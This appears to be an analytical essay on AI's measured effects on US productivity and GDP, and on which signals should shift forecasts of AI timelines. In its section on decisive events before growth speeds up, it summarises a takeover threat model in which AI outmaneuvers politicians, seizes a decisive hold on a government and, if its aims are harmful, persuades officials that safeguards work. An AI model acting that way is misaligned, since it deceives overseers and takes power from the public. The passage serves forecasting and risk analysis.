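Most of the growth in time saved at work came from new users. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that in late 2024, users saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, a saving of 2.17% of all work hours means the average user was saving 2.17 ÷ 0.392 ≈ 5.5% of their time, almost the same as in late 2024, although the models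 had improved greatly.

As with the time people spend using AI at work, new users may be lowering the average. The answer brackets could also hide some growth, because a programmer who saves five hours and one who hands three days of work to an AI agent would both choose "more than 4".

### What happens to a saved hour

An employee with a 40-hour week who says in a survey that the same work would have taken two more hours without AI may or may not be producing more per paid hour. If the employee finishes the usual work in 38 hours and spends the other two reading the news, output per paid hour hasn't changed. If the employee works all 40 hours and does what used to take 42, output per paid hour is 5% higher.

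Some evidence suggests that slack is common. *Dark Output Is Distorting AI Economics* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a survey of Korean workers in which AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but the time people saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in their output. The Korean researchers concluded that workers often took the saved time as leisure on the job. Errors in self-reports would also weaken the correlation, so it doesn't prove that all the saved time was lost. Bick expects slack to be temporary, because employers will eventually notice and ask for more. In a St. Louis Fed survey, *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, businesses said AI was already helping them expand output with existing staff.

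People may also misjudge how much time they save. In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had helped. The result may not apply to newer tools. Studies that count finished work have found real gains. Tsipursky cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant.

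Extra work raises GDP only if it leads to more sales or to quality improvements that are counted in the statistics. If a law firm's staff draft contracts faster but the firm finds no new clients, it will bill for the same number of contracts. If the lawyers instead write better contracts for the same fee, measured real output rises only if statisticians adjust the price index for the improvement.

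The survey can also miss gains. If a company automates a job completely and lays off the person who did it, output per hour may rise a lot, but nobody is left in that job to report time savings. This omission will matter more if AI agents take over whole jobs.

### Growth depends on the change in time savings

The survey team used a standard model of production to convert time savings into productivity. According to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the team estimated that savings of 1.6% of hours in early 2025 implied labor productivity 1.3% higher than it would have been without generative AI. The conversion factor is therefore about 0.8. The 1.3% is the total gain since ChatGPT's release and assumes that people put the saved time to productive use.

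The contribution to growth in a given year is roughly

$$0.8 \times r \times (s_t - s_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the share of hours saved this year, $s_{t-1}$ is the share a year earlier, and $r$ is the fraction of the potential gain that reaches recorded output. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, $s$ rose by 0.54 points. If $r$ is 1, AI added about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth. If half the gain went into slack or unrecorded quality, it added about 0.2. The rise over the year to the second quarter gives 0.3 and 0.15.

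Savings that stay at 2.2% of hours add nothing to annual productivity growth unless $r$ changes, so the fact that growth is also about 2% doesn't mean AI explains all of it. If employers turned all the slack into work, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1, productivity would get a one-time boost of about 0.9% even if AI saved no additional time.

Ordinary data revisions are as large as these effects. The Department of Labor (2026) first estimated that productivity grew 2.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported a revised figure of 2.5%.

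### Do industries that save more time grow faster?

Economists at the St. Louis Fed compared the time savings that workers in each industry reported with how far the industry's productivity growth had departed from its prepandemic trend. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, productivity growth was 2.7 points faster relative to trend for each additional percentage point of time savings, with a correlation of 0.32.

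A correlation of 0.32 means time savings account for about a tenth of the variation between industries ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$). The survey's published data cover 20 industries, according to Poleg. With 20 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Poleg averages each industry's data over three quarters because sampling error alone makes quarterly figures fluctuate. Such noise tends to weaken the measured correlation, so the true one could be stronger.

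The slope of 2.7 is also too steep for saved hours to explain. If workers spent each saved hour on more work, output should rise by about one hour's worth. In earlier data from the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, savings ranged from 0.6% of hours in leisure, accommodation and other services to 2.6% in information services. A slope of 2.7 would put those two industries 5.4 points apart, but the time savings could account for only about two. Full automation, which the survey misses, might explain some of the excess, as might anything else that helped office-based industries after the pandemic, such as remote work. The economists say the pattern doesn't prove causation.

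Subtracting each industry's earlier trend was a sensible precaution. The economist Ernie Tedeschi found that productivity is growing faster in industries with high AI adoption, but that it already was before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

Other comparisons are also inconclusive. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that AI adoption was associated with faster growth across industries but explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a few industries. EIG, a US think tank, found a positive but uncertain relationship. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity in their baseline model.

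### The national figures

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported an annualized rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone. The previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%, so a single strong quarter is weak evidence about AI's effect.

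Productivity growth averaged 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has averaged 2.4% since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate generative AI, although the timing seems to fit ChatGPT's release. Tedeschi found little change in total factor productivity and attributed the extra output to heavier use of existing capital.

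In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the national data, Imas reached a more optimistic conclusion in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and saw signs of AI gains in the revised data. By November, Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thought that AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but called the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Furman also estimated that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures describe extra demand and come from a simulation that leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

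In July, Furman gave a rough estimate that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). The survey's time savings imply a potential gain of about 1.7% by mid-2026, so the two estimates agree if a little under a third of that gain has reached measured output. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026 and sees no "AI miracle".

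### The productivity J-curve

Perhaps the gains are small because firms are still preparing for them. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" for technologies that require firms to reorganize. Firms first spend time on training, new routines and organizing their data. This work produces know-how, a valuable asset. National accounts record the hours but mostly don't record the know-how as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the know-how helps firms produce things they can sell, and measured productivity grows too fast.

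Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years it assigns five of them to work out how to use AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 3%.

| Year | Workers developing AI methods | Recorded output | Output including know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 5 | $9.5 million | $10.0 million |
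| 3 | 5 | $9.5 million | $10.0 million |
| 4 | 0 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |

Recorded productivity falls by 5% in the second year and rises by 8.4% in the fourth. If the accounts included know-how, valued here at the output the firm gave up to create it, productivity would stay flat and then rise by 3%. The extra $0.3 million a year also appears in total factor productivity as a free gain in efficiency, although the firm gave up $1 million of output to get it.

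As with time savings, measured growth depends on the yearly change. If firms devote the same share of their work to know-how every year, recorded output is too low but its growth rate is about right. For measured growth to be one percentage point too low each year, firms would have to move roughly another 1% of all working time into building know-how each year. That is 24 minutes a week for the average full-time worker, or about an hour for each of the 39% who use AI at work. An extra hour a week is plausible for one year, but after three years it would be three hours a week, more than those users say AI saves them.

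The New York Fed (2026) has applied the J-curve to the current transition, and some economists think the second phase has started. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford economist's view that the United States was entering this "harvest phase". Year-over-year productivity growth has since slowed from 2.5% to 2.1%. Total factor productivity should also be rising unusually fast in that phase, but neither Tedeschi nor Mihov found that it was.

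Those results are compatible with a J-curve still in its first phase, but also with AI having a small effect. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask workers how many hours they spend learning AI tools, testing them and redesigning their work. A J-curve large enough to matter requires many such hours, and more each year. Researchers could also follow firms that adopted AI at different times. Under the J-curve, each group's productivity should dip and then recover, with early adopters recovering first. If AI has a small effect, there should be little dip or recovery.

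Furman's description of businesses in the July article fits the J-curve. He said some firms had become less productive because they had hired people to explore AI and hadn't yet learned to use it well. He also said most firms weren't using it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had made substantial gains. These are an economist's impressions, but data on individual firms could test them.

Stock prices are less helpful, although investors should in principle pay more for firms with valuable know-how that doesn't appear in their accounts. Furman finds that seven companies tied to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in US stock values since ChatGPT's release. Their share prices mostly reflect expected sales of AI and equipment, so they are little help in judging whether an insurer or a hospital has learned to use AI.

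### "Dark output"

Under the J-curve, the missing output eventually shows up in the statistics. *AI Dark Output*, by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that much of what AI produces may never appear there. It defines dark output as value from AI that is invisible or badly distorted in GDP, prices, labor statistics or industry accounts. Some of this output replaces work people used to do, and some is work nobody did before because it cost too much.

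SemiAnalysis's example of the first kind is a firm that stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI. It concludes that GDP falls by $9,990, which is wrong because the service was an intermediate input. Suppose the firm sells $100,000 of goods both before and after the change and buys nothing else, and the service provider buys no inputs.

| Value added | Before | After |
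|---|---|---|
| Service provider | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $10 |
| Firm | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

GDP stays the same, and output per hour rises because the provider's staff no longer work those hours. If they find other work, GDP rises too, so this kind of substitution inside firms should tend to raise measured productivity.

The argument works better when the buyer is a household, whose purchases count directly in GDP. SemiAnalysis estimates that the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and that AI can now draft one for about $0.50. A price index that follows lawyers' fees would miss the drop to $0.50. The index might even rise, because lawyers would be left with the more complicated wills. Real spending on legal services would then fall even though people had just as many wills. This is the same situation as the family with the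 tutor, and total GDP would still depend on what people did with the money they saved.

New work is harder to assess. SemiAnalysis suggests that if a literature review costs $2 instead of $2,000, a firm will commission one before every project. Valuing each additional review at $2,000 would overstate its worth, since the firm chose not to buy it at that price. If the reviews change nothing, they add no output for statistics to miss. If they lead to better decisions, the firm should eventually sell more, spend less or make better products, and statistics would miss only the quality improvements that price indexes don't capture.

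SemiAnalysis points out that computing and mathematical work accounts for 37% of tokens in Anthropic's March 2026 usage data, yet software investment's contribution to GDP has stayed on its earlier trend. A lot of valuable software may be going unrecorded, or many tokens may produce little of value. The data don't show which explanation is right.

SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labor cost of tasks in categories where current AI could credibly replace people. The firm says to read it as "exposed labor, not missing output", and most of its evidence so far shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. The estimate covers only paid work, so it leaves out what households do for themselves with AI.

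## Whether GDP could track AI progress if it were measured well

Many forecasters define their milestones by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. David Roodman fitted a model to the long history of world output, and the model's median projection has output reaching infinity in 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo calculated in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth on this path would be fast enough to count as transformative by 2037.

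World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and Cotra's definition requires about 30%.

Such numbers seem possible because robots might one day do every job, including building more robots. If $K$ robots each produce $A$ robots' worth of output a year, and people invest a share $s$ of that output in more robots, the growth rate is

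$$\frac{s \times A \times K}{K} = sA$$

If each robot can build one more robot a year ($A = 1$) and people invest 30% of output, the economy grows by 30% a year. Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that the physical limit on $A$ must be far higher than one, because octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, argues that GDP growth could stay flat or fall while technology advanced rapidly, even if statisticians solved every problem described so far and GDP included the full value of free chatbots, new goods and home production.

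### How a new good can slow growth

Real growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, in which each good counts in proportion to what people spend on it:

$$g_t = \sum_i \sigma_{it}\, g_{it}$$

Here $g_{it}$ is the growth in the quantity of good $i$ in year $t$, and $\sigma_{it}$ is its share of spending. This formula covers consumption, but GDP has the same problem.

In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But as soon as they spend money on quartets, growth drops below 5%. If quartets take up 20% of spending, growth is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 4.2\%$.

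Growth then keeps falling. Food becomes so abundant that people care little about having more, so its price drops relative to the price of a concert, and its share of spending shrinks. With the preferences that Trammell assumes, once quantities are large,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{food}}}{\sigma_{\text{quartets}}} \approx \left(\frac{c_{\text{food}}}{c_{\text{quartets}}}\right)^{1-\theta}$$

where $c$ is the quantity of each good and $\theta$, which is greater than 1, controls how quickly people tire of having more. The next table sets $\theta$ at 2 and starts in the year when people spend equally on both.

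| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Real GDP also depends on the order of events. If all the musicians retire and nobody replaces them, people have as much food as if nobody had ever invented quartets. Yet real GDP is lower than it would have been without the invention, because it grew more slowly while there was music and the loss of the music reduced it further.

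Such oddities are impossible only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way whether rich or poor. Economists call these preferences common and homothetic. Real people don't have them, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on calories than someone who is starving.

In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never speeds up. Books are a little like this. Anyone can open *The Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. In the model, people pay only for goods that are less than a year from becoming free. A good that is $i$ years away takes up a share $-4i\ln i$ of spending, and its quantity grows at a rate of $1/(-i\ln i)$. Multiplying the two gives

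$$(-4i\ln i) \times \frac{1}{-i\ln i} = 4$$

for every such good, and averaging over all of them gives growth of 400% a year, forever. The 400% merely reflects the numbers Trammell chose. Growth is constant because people stop spending money on each good just as its output explodes.

Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP are almost always better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the centuries. But GDP can be a poor guide for comparing possible futures. Suppose researchers can raise output per worker by 5% a year if they all work on one good, or by $5/n$% a year if they divide their work among $n$ goods. With five goods, growth is only 1%, but people may much prefer a modest supply of five goods to a huge supply of one.

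### What better data could fix

Trammell distinguishes this "deep issue" from measurement errors such as new-goods bias, missing home production and unpriced benefits like better health. A perfect version of GDP-B would correct new-goods bias, but growth would still fall in the food example. It would head toward 1% even if the first concert went on sale at exactly its reservation price, so that its launch created no unrecorded surplus.

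Using fixed prices from an earlier year would remove the dependence on the order of events, but it could also give absurd results. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would be astronomical, even though the main change in people's lives would be free orange juice.

One good reply to Trammell is that novelty matters little to the result. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that activities with slow productivity growth, such as live music, can take up a rising share of spending and hold back the whole economy. That has been true throughout modern history, and faster technology could still raise growth. If AI raised the growth rate of food from 5% to 50% and that of quartets from 1% to 10%, overall growth would settle at 10% instead of 1%, which meets Cotra's definition exactly. On this view, growth would stay slow only if AI happened to arrive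 just as people shifted their spending to something that grows much more slowly.

But AI would also invent new goods, and Trammell argues that it could change the direction of economic history as well as its speed. If AI created holidays in orbit, for example, and these grew by 1% a year and came to dominate spending, GDP growth could return to 1%.

Some desires may have no limit. People who want ever larger computers or ever more space exploration would keep spending on them as they got cheaper. If AI could supply these things quickly, growth would be fast. Economic theory alone can't settle which kind of good people will want when they are a thousand times richer.

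Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, and that growth millions of times faster than today's is then a natural central case. But Trammell also gives one chance in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or the human touch, permanently keeps growth from rising more than about tenfold. Banning the rental of beaches would remove that bottleneck from GDP and make people worse off. In the other two-thirds of cases, Trammell sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at or below ten times today's rate anyway. The total is

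$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

These odds are rough, but an economist who expects machines to do essentially everything still sees about an even chance that growth never rises more than tenfold. Measuring GDP perfectly would therefore not make the growth-based definition sound. Sustained growth of 30% would be strong evidence of transformative technology, but growth of 3% would be much weaker evidence against it.

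### Decisive events before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo's objection would apply even if GDP tracked technology perfectly. Someone worried about AI risk mainly wants to know when people will lose most of their ability to reduce it, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return. The AI capabilities that could cause this loss may differ from those that could speed up GDP growth, and the two effects may take different amounts of time to appear.

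Suppose companies build AI in 2030 that can do most office work, but the economy takes six years to reorganize around it, so growth doesn't speed up until 2036. In 2032 they build AI that can outmaneuver politicians and generals, and within a year it gains a decisive hold on a major government. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI was built first.

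Kokotajlo gives several reasons why power might shift first. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might need only one very capable system and could pay a million dollars a day for it. An AI with harmful aims might at first only need to help persuade officials that existing safeguards work, a claim many respected people would already be making. Governments in a new cold war might also keep their best AI off the market.

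A technological advantage can decide who holds power without raising economic growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This is a loose precedent for AI. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so one might expect growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI might also be capable enough to cause a point of no return. A better argument for growth coming first is that companies can distribute software far faster than they could build railways or power stations. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might come first and claims only that the two events are loosely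 connected.

When Kokotajlo was writing, some argued that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see nearly the same chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World growth in 2025 was far below 8%, which is a reason to lower the odds of explosive growth by 2032, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could automate AI research by then.

### The case for keeping growth as a test

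GDP growth is hard to fake. A company can raise its model's benchmark score by training it on similar problems, but it can't inflate the output of millions of businesses that way. Statisticians can shift measured growth by a fraction of a percentage point by changing a deflator, as BEA did with consumer software, but no plausible change of method would turn 3% growth into 30%.

Growth also reflects bottlenecks that tests of individual skills miss. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest one limits the total. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, their formula for output becomes

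$$Y = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/Y_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$. If there are ten tasks and each has an output of 10, total output is 1. If AI raises nine of them to infinity, total output rises only to 10. After that one-time gain, the economy grows only as fast as the tenth task. An AI system could be superhuman at 90% of the tests in a benchmark and leave long-run growth where it was.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks past technology had automated, a step they call "heroic". But their result that partial automation can have limited effects depends on the assumption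 that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, not on the exact dates.

Finally, growth concerns things people care about, including incomes and the money available for pensions and hospitals. Someone who wants to know when AI will do most paid work should expect the change to show up to some extent in output or income. Trammell also concedes that growth might be a fair measure of how fast the world *feels* like it is changing, if people's attention to things is roughly proportional to their spending on them.

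GDP's sensitivity to bottlenecks is useful for judging AI's effect on the whole economy, but not for judging whether a few laboratories have automated AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version published in 2021), looked for signs that would appear before an economic singularity, a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly.

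The main question is how easily information can replace labor and other inputs. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, describes a simulation in which technology makes capital 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Because substitution is easy, firms rely increasingly on the improving input, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. If substitution is difficult, better computers eventually stop mattering because some other input is always scarce.

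Consumers could also raise growth by shifting their spending toward fast-improving goods, although Nordhaus shows that this alone cannot make growth unlimited. But in data on 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012, categories whose prices rose relative to others tended to take a larger share of spending. This somewhat supports the pattern in Trammell's food example, though the data cover broad existing categories, not goods that AI might invent.

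Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the main results, reports that productivity and wage growth were slowing and that the stock of capital was falling relative to output. Capital's share of income was rising, but would have taken roughly a century to approach 100%. Information technology's share of capital was also rising, but would have taken more than a century to become dominant.

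Those last two extrapolations are weak evidence against a singularity, because the hypothesis is that the pace will increase. A commenter on the forum also objected that the tests rely on little data, all of it fairly short-term, and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab began publishing monthly readings of similar indicators as the Takeoff Tracker, which it soon renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of Nordhaus's six tests it kept.

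| Sign of a singularity | Treatment in the tracker |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Included |
| Capital's share of income rises | Included |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Included |
| Capital easily replaces labor | Left out, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Capital rises relative to output | Left out, because full automation might eventually lower the ratio |
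| Unrecorded productivity growth rises | Left out for want of regular data |

The lab expanded the three remaining tests and added others, such as interest rates and energy use, to make 12 indicators. Two of them measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making the product, and the machines that make it, without any labor, which is the condition under which robots could multiply as in the formula $sA$.

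To score an indicator, the lab estimates its trend and usual fluctuations up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates many paths after 2019, centered on the trend's 2010 level, and compares the latest one-year average with them. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

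| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and primary energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector |
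| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence" of transformation. Its earlier reading, for May 2026, had seven neutral ratings, three mild and two strong (*AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). Only the rating for real interest rates has changed since, from neutral to mild.

Six of the 12 indicators reached mild or strong ratings. If they had merely fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about one in five, or two or three, would have done so by chance. But several of the indicators measure overlapping things, and holding the trend flat after 2010 favors any series that keeps rising. For example, a share that stood at 40% in 2010 and kept climbing by a quarter of a point a year, as it had before, would reach 44% in 2026 and could earn a strong rating without any acceleration. The lab chose this rule so that persistent trends would count as evidence. Both indicators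 with strong ratings are continuing long upward trends that began before generative AI, so they are poor evidence that AI has changed the economy's course.

Trammell's objection applies more to the growth indicators than to capital's share of income, which is a ratio of two sums of money and so needs no deflator and doesn't average the growth rates of goods and services such as food and quartets. Trammell, who helped develop the tracker, suggests using energy use to measure how fast humanity is consuming the resources available to it, and a combination of interest rates and the value people place on staying alive to measure how well off they are.

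Narrower data can also show changes that an economy-wide average hides. In a sample of payroll records, the lab found that since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Workers of that age made up only 7.4% of the sample. Researchers disagree about the cause. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain a similar decline in junior hiring.

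Only one test on Nordhaus's list, unrecorded productivity growth, is designed to measure gains that the national accounts miss. The lab plans to add this test using GDP-B. But the latest yearly rise in AI's estimated consumer surplus is about 0.2% of GDP, which is probably too small to change the neutral rating for output growth.

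## Which measurements should move a forecast of AI timelines

Some forecasts are about when AI will be able to do a particular task, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program without help. Others are about when AI will automate AI research, or when it will transform the economy by doing most paid work or raising growth to 30% a year. A measurement that helps predict one of these dates can be nearly useless for predicting another.

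*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A company could reach that point long before AI is widely adopted elsewhere, while most insurers and hospitals are still using it to draft emails.

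### How far a signal should move the odds

A signal should move a forecast only if it is more likely, or less likely, when the milestone is near than when it is far off. Write the odds as the probability that the milestone is near divided by the probability that it is far. Bayes' rule is then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{far})}$$

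The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the forecaster should ignore the signal, however striking it is.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that AI will automate AI research within two years. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Signal | Chance if near | Chance if far | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot surplus grows by at least 40% in a year | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
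| Chatbot surplus grows by less | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 17% |
| Auditors find AI research moving twice as fast as before | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Auditors find no such speed-up | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 11% |

Consumer surplus can grow quickly whether AI timelines are short or long, for example when people form habits or older alternatives close down, so its growth should barely change a forecast. A doubling in research speed should change the forecast a good deal, because a company on its way to automating research will probably first go through a period when AI only speeds research up.

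A less reliable measurement should move the forecast less. If auditors make enough errors to report a doubling 30% of the time even when the milestone is far off, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2 and the new probability from 50% to 33%. Forecasters also can't multiply the likelihood ratios of two signals that share the same data. For example, a record score on a set of benchmarks and a speed-up calculated from those benchmarks are largely one piece of evidence.

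### Revenue, tokens and investment

Wider use can bring milestones forward because revenue and the investment it attracts pay for computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the first months of 2026.

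Part of that acceleration comes from adding up the revenues of companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company sells $10 billion of AI a year and grows 3.5-fold annually, while another sells $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it accounts for most of the total.

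Revenue is a poor measure of how much people use AI because it leaves out free use and most AI that companies bundle into other products. Only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. These omissions matter less when estimating how much computing power a company can afford, because that depends on its cash income, and free users are a cost.

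Revenue can also be evidence of what AI can do, if customers have had a chance to check the work. A firm that buys a trial subscription may only be following a fashion, but if it renews for a third year to process insurance claims that it once paid people to handle, the system probably does the job. Developers who pay for each token also respond quickly to better models. Epoch AI found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, moved to the newest one within two months. But renewals confirm an ability only after it exists, so they are more useful for checking a forecast about a task than for making one.

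Token counts include free use but exaggerate its growth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that the company's token volume had grown 50-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5- to 3-fold, so Epoch AI estimated that tokens per user had grown up to 20-fold. Some of that growth may have come from longer answers. If answers lengthen by a factor of 2.2 a year, as Korinek and McKelvey found, a tenfold rise in tokens over a year means only about 4.5 times as many answers. Bundling AI into other products inflates the count further, because a search engine uses tokens to write a summary whether or not anyone reads it.

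Investment is closer to a cause of AI progress. Korinek and McKelvey put US spending on AI computing at $219 billion in 2025, but this pays for free chatbots and bundled features as well as research. A company could double its computing power and use all of the increase to make videos for free users. Investors may also be acting on the same forecasts that their spending is supposed to confirm. It is still unclear how much ordinary demand supports the spending. Allen suggests that heavy token use in a few fields such as software engineering might be enough to justify it, and calls for more research.

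### Capability indexes

Tests of AI models are more direct evidence of what they can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

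The November 11, 2026 issue of Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This five-point rise took about two months, but would have taken more than four at a rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later.

One quick rise in the best score is weak evidence of a new trend, because records come unevenly. In 2025 the best score rose by 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5 came out, and then by 2.8 points in six weeks. The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, scored 162, with a 90% confidence interval from 159 to 166.

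Epoch AI also revises old scores as it adds data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November newsletter did. A forecaster who subtracted June's 162 from November's 174 would therefore count some of the revision as progress. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

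Models that score high on the index cannot yet do a researcher's job. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a test of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate Epoch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test from the following month of six models, including the two at the top of the index, and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. These results partly offset the record scores in a forecast of research automation.

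### How long a task AI can finish

METR, which ran the trial of programmers, instead measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

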